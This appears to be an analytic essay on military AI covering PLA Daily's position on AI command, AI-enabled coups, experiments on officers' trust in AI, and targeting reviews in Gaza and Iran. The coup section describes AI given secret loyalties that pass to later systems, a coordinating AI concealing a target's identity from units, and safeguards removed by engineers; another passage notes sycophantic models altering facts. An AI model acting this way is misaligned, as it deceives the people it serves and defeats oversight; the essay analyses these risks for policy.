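The PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, rejects the idea of replacing commanders with AI. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles for phrases about AI and command. Articles stating that human commanders keep the final say or the responsibility when they use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share of them that included this statement grew from just under 5 percent to about 6 percent. The newspaper's usual reason is that only a person can bear responsibility for war, which American military instructors also teach.

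PLA Daily has also favoured the reverse of a minotaur, an arrangement in which people plan and AI carries out the plan, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?* (2025). In an article cited in Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), the newspaper warned that front-line troops might rely on language models so heavily that the models' advice replaces their training manuals.

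Lim cautions that PLA Daily prints only what the authorities allow, so its articles show the official position and not what officers believe. Xi could also use AI to make decisions that now belong to generals and colonels without breaking the official promise that a human commander decides, because he is a human commander himself.

Bad data may be a bigger obstacle than PLA Daily's objections. Officers who have seen their superiors purged have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. If an AI learns from their reports, it will give Xi the same false picture and make it look precise. Chinese leaders know that officers do this, since military regulations issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". But Lim found no article in the newspaper connecting the pressure purges put on officers to the quality of the data for military AI.

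AI that relies on cameras or sonar is less exposed to this problem, as Lim points out, so Xi could use it to check some of what his officers report. A drone can count the tanks in a yard, but it can't show whether the crews have trained properly or would fight. The AI might also be sycophantic. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that PLA Daily has warned about models that alter facts to match a user's biases. Because Xi has removed so many senior officers, he has fewer people left who might tell him that the AI is wrong.

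Replacing distrusted officers with AI also means trusting the engineers who train and maintain it. There are fewer engineers than officers to watch, but a disloyal engineer could do far more damage than a disloyal colonel. Xi has a strong motive to centralise command through AI, and the PLA is buying some of the tools, but there is little evidence so far that he has begun using them this way.

### Refusing an unlawful order

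An army that needs fewer people to carry out its orders also has fewer people who can refuse them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this central to their argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power illegally has needed the help of many soldiers and officials. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, other commanders stalled, and the coup collapsed within days. If machines do the work of those soldiers, a leader needs only the machines and the few people who control them.

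Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could insist that military AI be loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone who helps build the AI could give it a secret loyalty, which it could pass on to later systems it helps design. Or a small group could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or developing weapons. The army wouldn't need to be fully automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out of the way.

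Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of ten officers, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If AI reduces the number of officers needed to two, the chance that both obey is 64 percent. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so their decisions aren't independent, but a leader who needs fewer people would still find it easier to get the order carried out.

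A coordinating AI could weaken this check even if a person still approved every attack. It could order one company to block a road and another to cut the power to a building, without telling either that the building was the parliament. It could also choose which officer received each strike request, so a leader who expected objections could have it send the doubtful requests to officers who never refuse.

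Davidson and colleagues recommend building AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with a coup. Such an AI could be more dependable than soldiers, because it wouldn't fear prison and every copy would refuse. But if its training failed, or someone removed this safeguard, every copy would obey orders to help. In the calculation above, a thousand copies of one model therefore count as a single officer.

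Commanders may also dislike an AI that can refuse unlawful orders, because it may sometimes misread a situation and refuse a lawful order in the middle of a battle. Governments could reduce this problem by having the AI refuse only in a few clear cases, such as an order to attack the country's own legislature. That would do little to prevent war crimes abroad, but it would help guard against a coup without much affecting how the army fights.

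Governments could also require officials from separate institutions to agree before anyone changes the military AI's instructions. This helps little if the president can dismiss them all, so at least one should answer to the legislature or the courts. Another option is to buy AI from several companies, so that a hidden loyalty in one system couldn't spread through the whole force. Using several systems would make coordination harder, though, and give up part of the benefit of a central AI.

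A third reply is that soldiers are a weaker safeguard than this argument implies, because they often obey unlawful orders. In 1968 US soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Some refused to take part, but the killing continued. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the PLA's 38th Group Army into Beijing against protesters. His superiors removed him and later imprisoned him. The army went in under other officers and killed many civilians. An AI that reliably refused such orders would be better than the soldiers who carried them out.

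But Xu's superiors had to find officers willing to replace him, and the plotters in Moscow couldn't find enough people willing to act. A leader whose AI refuses an order may need only a few engineers willing to change it. So a government that relies on AI to refuse unlawful orders also has to control who can retrain it.

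## Do officers trust AI too much or too little?

Officers are supposed to catch a coordinating AI's mistakes before those mistakes kill anyone, so they must be willing to disagree with it, but they gain nothing from it if they never accept its advice. An officer with calibrated trust relies on a system as much as its accuracy warrants. People have died both from too much trust, which leads an officer to follow wrong advice (automation bias), and from too little, which leads an officer to reject correct advice (algorithm aversion).

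### Two ways to shoot down the wrong aircraft

In March 2003, days into the Iraq war, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a US Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The battery's crew had little time to decide, trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. That makes sense in a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were in the air.

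The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in the Persian Gulf in July 1988. They were fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards them. Crew members reported a fighter descending to attack, but the ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code. The captain fired, and all 290 people on the airliner died. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use this case in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) to argue that aversion to automation can do as much harm as automation bias.

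Neither accident was purely a matter of too much or too little trust. The Tornado apparently wasn't sending the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, so the Patriot crew's own check seemed to confirm the computer's answer. The Vincennes crew seem to have misread the data in the confusion, more than they considered the computer's assessment and rejected it. To separate the effects of trust from those of confusion and bad luck, researchers have to control the machine's advice.

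### When the advice is wrong

Kahn and colleagues did this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. Cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. A team member then usually offered an identification, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer.

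The team member was either an AI or a human analyst. Cadets also read that it had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them. Its advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had been to university, drawn from a 2022 survey in nine countries that used the same test.

In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to get the answer, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages are of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

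The adjustment for practice scores matters because the civilians got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given them about 50, while the cadets got 77 percent. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remains after the adjustment, and Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain it. They admit they can't prove this, because people choose to go to West Point and chatbots spread widely in the three years between the surveys.

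The cadets were more likely than the civilians to find AI exciting and to see many good uses for it, but slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The civilians hardly responded to either description.

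Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust, which it would be if the description of an adviser's testing had predicted how often it was wrong. But in the experiment, well-tested and half-tested advisers were wrong equally often. The cadets were responding to a sentence about testing that they couldn't check. Officers will be in the same position when an army tells them a system has passed its tests, so their trust can be only as well founded as the tests.

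Australian trainee officers almost completely ignored wrong advice in a study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* The 81 trainees played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near friendly soldiers, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a camera or phone. They could click to shoot, but only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

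The labels, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions, though the trainees needed help. If the researchers' model is an ordinary logit (a standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome), its figures for the sharper clips in the first series imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when the stranger had a camera. They would then have shot most of the people holding cameras, with or without a correct label.

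Dobos and colleagues warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them all. The trainees could also see the stranger for themselves, and people tend to trust what they see over a second-hand report, but an officer who receives a strike request from a central AI often has only the AI's view of the target. The sample was also small, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

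### When the advice is right

In their West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues counted algorithm aversion, or distrust of AI, in a way that inflates its rate. They report aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the civilians', several times the rate of automation bias, or excessive trust, in either group.

Kahn and colleagues counted a trial as aversion if the AI was right and the cadet did not switch to its answer. This seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to switch to. The number of trials supports this reading. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and an AI gave advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. That gives about 524 trials, close to the 516 analysed. Keeping only the trials in which the AI and the cadet disagreed would have left far fewer.

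The AI was right in about 258 of the 516 trials, and 229 of these count as aversion. That 89 percent rate probably overstates how often the cadets rejected good advice, because it appears to include trials in which they agreed with the AI from the start. If their first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as they were during practice, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 258 trials. That leaves about 59 real disagreements, and they switched to the AI's answer in 29 of them, or about half. If the time limit cut their accuracy to 65 percent, there were about 90 disagreements, and they accepted the advice in about a third of them.

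Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. There is also a more basic difficulty, which is that the advice was worthless. Let p be the chance that a cadet's first answer is right and q the chance that the AI's answer is right. If their errors are independent, the AI is right in this share of their disagreements:

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

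In the experiment, the cadets' own accuracy (p) was 0.77 and the AI's (q) was 0.5, so the AI would be right in only 23 percent of disagreements. A cadet who always ignored it would have scored best. If q were 0.95, the AI would be right in 85 percent of disagreements, and a cadet who ignored it would do badly. The experiment shows that cadets can resist useless advice, but not whether they would listen to excellent advice, as commanders would have to do with strong AI.

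Better evidence of aversion comes from two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and asked participants to decide on strikes. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference was largest for strikes that would cause a lot of civilian harm, and the researchers found no automation bias.

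This fits senior officers' practice of reserving the riskiest strikes for themselves. It is hard to reconcile with reports of hasty approvals in Gaza, though people may be more careful when they know researchers are watching than on a night shift. Shereshevsky himself warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

A preference for human analysts is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable as they are. Israeli personnel may have had good reasons to think it wasn't. To establish aversion in the strict sense, researchers would need to show that people rejected recommendations known to be right.

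When the researchers gave participants more detailed information, the gap between the software and the human analysts disappeared. Explanations also led people to consider the recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). That is encouraging if the explanation lets an officer check the evidence, for example by listing the intercepts behind a recommendation. But a good explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Strong AI can write a fluent case for nearly anything, so it could overcome officers' aversion even when it doesn't deserve their trust.

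### What would make officers trust it

Officers who will help decide which systems the US military adopts say they want accuracy, few civilian deaths and a person involved. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers studying at the Army and Navy war colleges, from whom the services will draw future generals and admirals. He asked each officer to imagine a large war in which the Army uses a new AI technology (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Each officer read nine versions, in which nine features varied at random, and rated their trust in each version from one to five. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to his article for the Modern War Institute.

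Because the features vary independently, an analyst can estimate how much each one changes trust on average. Trust in the table runs from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), so 0.25 equals one point on the original scale.

| Change in the imagined AI | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| The most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
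| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Gathering intelligence instead of making strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths mattered most by far, lowering officers' trust by about one and a quarter points on the five-point scale. Full autonomy lowered it by about a third of a point, less than maximum precision raised it. Averaged over all kinds of mission, then, officers would trust a very precise autonomous system about as much as a moderately precise one that shares control with a person. Better technology seems able to outweigh their objection to autonomy.

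Lushenko found that full autonomy reduced trust by a further 0.12 when it was combined with strikes. One officer wanted strike systems to be more than 95 percent precise if there was no human to hold accountable. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, that would mean rejecting even strong AI with a perfect record, but the officer also accepted that AI is a big part of the future.

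Officers also trusted manual operation less than shared control, so more human involvement didn't always increase their trust. Their trust didn't depend on which other countries had adopted the technology, including China and Russia. That counts against the idea that rivalry will make officers trust autonomous weapons, though rivalry may still make governments buy them.

Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as those leaders make in a crisis. The scenarios specify the technology's precision, the type of mission and the number of casualties, so they seem at least as relevant to decisions about weapons. They also give officers the outcome in advance, whereas a real commander has to decide whether to trust a system before knowing how many civilians it will kill.

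Younger people may demand less of AI. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the same survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at ordinary US universities. He reports in the Modern War Institute article that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with AI that misidentified more targets, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. They may have seemed less cautious than the West Point cadets because they were judging imaginary machines, whereas the West Point cadets had to identify aircraft themselves. If their greater trust reflects their generation, reluctance among senior officers will fade as the current ones retire.

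DARPA has tested whether people trust an AI more when it shares their priorities. Its In the Moment programme uses triage, deciding which casualties to treat first, because experts often disagree about the right answer. For example, medics might disagree about whether to treat a badly wounded attacker before a lightly wounded victim. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a plan to score how closely an algorithm's decisions match a person's, then test whether a closer match makes people more willing to delegate to it.

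*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article on decisions of this kind, concludes that people are more likely to trust an AI and delegate to it when its decision-making attributes match their own. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay lists the same finding among the programme's results, for AI that matches a person on several attributes at once. Kitware, a software company that built some of the algorithms, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that its aligned versions received higher trust ratings than the baseline models.

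These are the closest experiments to delegating a decision about who lives, but the participants are trying to save lives, and some aren't soldiers or medics. Shortland, Cohn and colleagues ran a pilot study of trust in triage software with 263 civilians, chosen because they had no medical training. An officer may delegate triage, where every choice helps somebody, and still refuse to delegate an attack.

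The finding also suggests that commanders could trust strong AI more than they should. An AI that has learned a commander's priorities will recommend what the commander would have chosen, and the commander will find that reassuring. But learning those priorities doesn't make the AI any better at telling a rocket launcher from a lorry. And if its recommendations always match what the commander would have chosen, it offers little benefit beyond saving time.

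### Approving what they don't trust

Officers may adopt a system they distrust. In another survey at the two war colleges that October, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko asked officers about trust and support separately. Some officers read about an AI that made either tactical or strategic decisions, with either people or machines overseeing it. A baseline group read about an AI without these details.

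Officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight, with trust 18.8 percent lower than the baseline group's. When people oversaw strategic decisions, trust was 10.5 percent lower. But support for AI that made tactical decisions under machine oversight was about 6.5 percent higher than the baseline, and significantly higher than officers' trust in it. This arrangement is the closest of the four to delegating lethal decisions on the battlefield.

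Lushenko suggests that officers feel obliged to accept forms of warfare they would not choose, because US military concepts already assume them. Armies also often buy weapons that don't work well yet, so an officer could support a programme simply in the hope that engineers will fix its faults. Either way, a survey that finds officers distrust autonomous weapons doesn't show that they will oppose them.

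An army's procedures can also require soldiers to trust AI. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing instructions tell soldiers to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation, not from bias in the person using it. The Patriot crews were closer to this situation than to that of a cadet choosing whether to take advice.

Voters are unlikely to prevent commanders from delegating lethal decisions to AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from one to seven. A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, but its average score fell below the midpoint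 of four only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

People who thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less supportive of that system, but support depended much more on whether people thought AI was good for society. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues think some may believe their own country needs a dangerous technology. The question described a defensive system, and an offensive one would probably have had less support. Even so, a government that let machines defend its troops would face less public resistance than one might expect from talk of "killer robots".

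### A commander under fire

Nobody in these experiments was in danger. Lushenko says his survey doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, and the other experiments don't either. The participants also encountered the AI for only a few minutes, whereas a wartime commander would work with it for months.

Fear may matter more than any general attitude to machines. The Patriot crew believed a computer's report of an incoming missile, while the Vincennes crew disregarded data that pointed to a harmless aircraft. Both crews concluded that they were under attack. The Australian trainees, who had friendly soldiers to protect, also seem to have erred mostly by shooting. This is only a handful of cases, but it suggests that frightened people will follow an AI's recommendation to fire and overrule a recommendation to wait.

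The Israeli results fit this pattern if the participants were judging strikes on other people rather than defending themselves. Someone at a desk weighing a strike near civilians has time to worry about killing them, and doubts about the software are a reason to say no. A captain who may be facing an incoming missile worries about the crew and feels too endangered to act on the same doubts. Researchers could test this by having the AI recommend "shoot" in half the trials and "hold fire" in the other half, then comparing how often frightened or exhausted participants overrule each recommendation. None of these studies reports that comparison.

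Long use would probably push commanders towards trusting AI too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If an AI is right 99 times in 100, an officer who reviews 20 of its recommendations a week will encounter a mistake about once every five weeks, and may not notice it because by then checking will feel like a waste of time. The West Point cadets had an adviser that was wrong half the time, so they had no chance to get used to trusting it.

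Researchers also count it as automation bias when people miss an attack because the software didn't flag it. Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure this because their participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Such omissions could be the more common problem with a central AI that condenses reports.

None of these experiments gave officers a strong AI that could answer their questions, defend its advice and remember what persuaded them last time. No officer handed over a real lethal decision and faced the consequences. From the surveys, we can reasonably expect officers to be wary of such a system at first, especially for strikes near civilians, but the surveys are a poor guide to what officers will do when the system has been right for six months and the enemy is getting through.

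## Is approval still a decision when AI proposes targets by the thousand?

Even an officer who trusts an AI exactly as much as it deserves can't find a mistake in a file they have no time to read. Approval is a decision only if the officer could have refused, and that depends mostly on arrangements other people have made. The officer needs time to look at the evidence, and some of that evidence must come from outside the software that proposed the target. Officers must also be able to refuse often without losing their posts. The army has to record refusals, or nobody will know whether officers ever refuse.

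In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an essay for a Canadian think tank, Marijan adds training to these conditions. Marijan also wants operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions well enough for independent reviewers to trace who was responsible.

A record of refusals is easy to misread, because 1,000 approvals in a row could mean that the software is very accurate or that the officer has stopped reading the proposals. Some airport security services address the same problem by inserting pictures of guns into X-ray images of ordinary luggage and counting how many their screeners catch. An army could similarly add false targets to the queue, with a block to stop anyone firing at them.

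### A thousand proposals in a day

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and an officer has to approve or reject each one.

| Time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | People needed on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |

At 20 seconds per target, one officer can finish the list in less than a shift. That is enough time to read a name, look at a picture and click. With half an hour per target, the officer could open the original reports, check their dates, compare them with this week's pictures and call someone who knows the district.

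Suppose also that one proposal in ten is wrong and that reviewers catch half of the wrong ones. The list then contains 100 bad targets, and 50 wrong attacks go ahead, each with an officer's approval. If another team reviews the list independently and catches half of the remaining errors, 25 are left. But if both teams rely on the same out-of-date file, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the number could stay close to 50.

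The result depends heavily on the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch, which is hard to measure because someone has to establish afterwards which targets were wrong. Longer reviews should raise that share, but only if reviewers have information that could reveal an error.

### Lavender and the rules in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender in the war in Gaza to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him anonymously that they had often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man. They also said the military knew the system was wrong about one time in ten.

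The Israeli military denied this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post and conclude that the early accounts of approvals in seconds were "likely incorrect". They think the way the military used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept before an attack. They make this point in a footnote and cite only Dwoskin, so it doesn't settle the matter. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and the military has an interest in defending its procedures. Without the military's logs, outsiders can't establish how long a typical approval took.

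The two explanations are compatible, though, because the confidence score commanders require also affects how long reviewers have to check each name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software scores every man in a city by how likely he is to be a fighter. If commanders accept only very high scores, it proposes 1,000 men, including 50 civilians. If they accept lower scores, it proposes 5,000 men, including 1,000 civilians. Fifty reviewers working eight hours each would have 24 minutes per name under the strict rule, but less than five under the loose one, with twenty times as many errors to find.

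Abraham's sources also described a rule that allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior fighter. The commanders who set that rule had already made much of the decision. An officer who applied it faithfully would be following orders, whether the review took 20 seconds or an hour.

This might also explain why officers in a war could readily approve a targeting system's proposals when participants in Shereshevsky's experiment were wary of such proposals. The participants were judging strikes for a study, while officers also have rules, and a proposal that meets those rules is difficult to refuse.

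### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). In March, Palantir, which makes the software, posted a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people previously had to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems (KTVZ).

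US forces struck 1,000 or more targets in the first 24 hours, ten times the number before Maven, according to *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026). In May, Stanley told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). That is about 170 a day if spread evenly over the eleven weeks before the hearing, but Stanley wrote that it had taken "just weeks", so the rate during the bombing was probably higher.

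These numbers don't show that officers approved targets hastily. If each review takes half an hour, 11 officers working eight-hour shifts can review 170 targets in a day. Reviewing a thousand in a day would take 63 officers, but the opening strikes of a planned war usually come from lists prepared in advance, so officers may have reviewed many of those targets over months. The pressure on reviewers should be greatest later, when forces have used up those lists and want new targets at once.

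Stanley also wrote that the systems had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and elsewhere in the statement that synchronising targeting in the region took hours instead of weeks. Neither figure measures how long an officer spends on an approval. If software gathers the evidence in seconds and the officer still studies it for half an hour, the attack is much faster and the approval is as careful as before. A commander could also use some of the saved time for more checking. But Stanley reported no figures for refusals, wrong targets or civilian deaths, so the count of targets struck is weak support for his claim that the question was no longer whether the approach works but how to extend it to more than three million users.

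Leaders of the House Armed Services Committee told reporters they had no clear picture of how US forces were using AI in the war, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. The committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, said, "My plate is full already, I'm not looking for detail like that."

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 157 people according to Marijan and more than 170 according to Klare, most of them students. In March the New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible. The next day, in a letter quoted by Common Dreams, more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Hegseth whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. If so, they asked,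 "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?"

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike. Marijan writes that later reporting pointed to it, rather than to AI itself, as the likely cause. Wilbanks and Chappell write that, as of July, nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. They also note reports that commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date.

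The Pentagon has been slow to publish anything that would settle the matter. It began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The results were still secret when lawmakers demanded them on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reported that US officials had known within hours that their forces were responsible. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with a strong motive to publicise such a finding, so its account needs confirmation, although it fits what American journalists had reported by then.

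AI may have played a part even if the information was old. Maven is designed to combine data from many sources, so it could have presented an old entry to planners as if it were current. It could also have displayed the date correctly to people who then ignored it. Or planners may have chosen the target without Maven. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened, and each would need a different remedy.

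If commanders did bypass warnings, longer reviews would not have saved the school, because someone already had the right information and the army had no rule requiring it to stop the strike after a warning. To approve a strike, an officer needs both the time to find an error and the power to act on it.

AI-assisted targeting had a publicly known victim before Minab. The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first person known to have died in an airstrike for which officials acknowledged using AI. He died in February 2024 during one of dozens of US attacks on Iranian-backed militias and forces aligned with the government in Iraq and Syria, according to Newswav. The acknowledgement that AI helped with the targeting doesn't show that it mistook him for a fighter, since a bystander can die in a strike on a correctly identified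 target.

### The hearing of 16 September

Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of targeting decisions, and they did not limit this warning to autonomous weapons. AI is doing more of the finding and recommending of targets, which leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

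The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), names five witnesses, including Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA. None represented the Pentagon. The commission is a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but can't pass bills, so the hearing put the objection on record without obliging the military to answer it.

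Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) describes armed forces using AI to help pick targets, decide how much force to apply and judge the likely cost in civilian lives. If software supplies all of that, a reviewer has to check the amount of force and the casualty estimate as well as the target, in the time available. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (June 2026) calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the kill chain.

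Retired commanders interviewed by Task & Purpose were more favourable. General Joseph Votel supports using AI to help select targets because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people. Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, draws the line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Most of the witnesses' critics would probably accept that line too. But an army can cross it without changing anyone's formal authority, by lengthening the list of targets without adding reviewers.

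### What the software leaves out

Suppose the intelligence on a walled compound includes two reports of armed men and one of children arriving every morning. Software that condenses thousands of reports a day leaves the children out of the officer's file as irrelevant, because its task is to find armed men. The two remaining reports agree and nothing in the file is false, so after studying it carefully for half an hour, the officer approves the strike.

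The filtering problem is that an officer can examine what the software selected but not what it left out, and may not suspect that anything is missing. Spending more time on the same file won't reveal what was omitted. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, an AI system also limits independent judgment by how it ranks information and frames the choice. An officer who sees the compound at the top of a list headed "high confidence" starts with a different impression of it than one who sees three reports in no particular order.

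An army could have people read a random sample of the discarded reports. This is more likely to work if important omissions are common. If 1 percent of discarded reports should have reached an officer, the chance that a sample of 200 contains none of them is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, so the audit will probably find at least one. If only one in 1,000 should have, the chance of finding none is about 82 percent. Rare omissions can therefore go unnoticed through many audits, and the report about the children might be one of them.

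For the riskiest targets, reviewers could themselves search the original reports for reasons not to attack. This would give up some of the time the software saved, but it addresses the problem directly. The army would also have to give reviewers access to the reports and to people who can interpret them.

The same filter can hide the mistake after the strike. The Institute for National Strategic Studies warns that commanders may judge results through the data systems that informed the decision, and so infer what happened instead of observing it. If a file lists a school as a barracks and the bomb lands where the planners aimed it, the file will afterwards list a destroyed barracks. The strike will count as a success, and engineers who use such records to improve the software will train it to treat the target as a good one. To catch the error, somebody has to inspect the site without relying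 on the file or listen to people who were there.

### More reviewers or fewer targets

An army that wants careful approvals can usually staff them. Stanley put the number of Maven users at more than 50,000, with hundreds working in it at once, so 63 reviewers would be about one user in 800. It would be harder to find 63 people who know the area, can read the intelligence and have the rank to refuse a colonel. But armies can train such people before a war for far less than they spend on the missiles.

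Commanders can also cap the number of targets at what their reviewers can handle. Twenty reviewers working eight-hour shifts can complete 320 half-hour reviews a day. A commander who accepts that limit will have to leave some targets alone, and may lose soldiers if one of them is a rocket launcher about to fire. Waiting is less risky in a bombing campaign against warehouses and barracks, because most of those targets will still be there the next day.

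Giving every target equal review time is wasteful. If 800 of the 1,000 targets are isolated launchers and radars, reviewers could spend five minutes on each of those and two hours on each of the other 200, which are near homes and schools. This would take about 467 hours, less than the 500 needed to give every target half an hour. But whether software or a person sorts the targets, the sorting relies on the same files, so a school wrongly listed as an isolated barracks will get only a five-minute review.

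More time doesn't guarantee better choices. In 1991, staff officers working without AI put the Al Firdos bunker on a target list and didn't discover that civilians slept there. People who study a file for longer may only become surer of its conclusion. Reviewers can also reject correct targets. In the example of 1,000 proposals, if they reject 5 percent of the 900 correct ones, the army misses 45 enemy targets while stopping 50 wrong attacks. A commander under fire will notice the missed targets.

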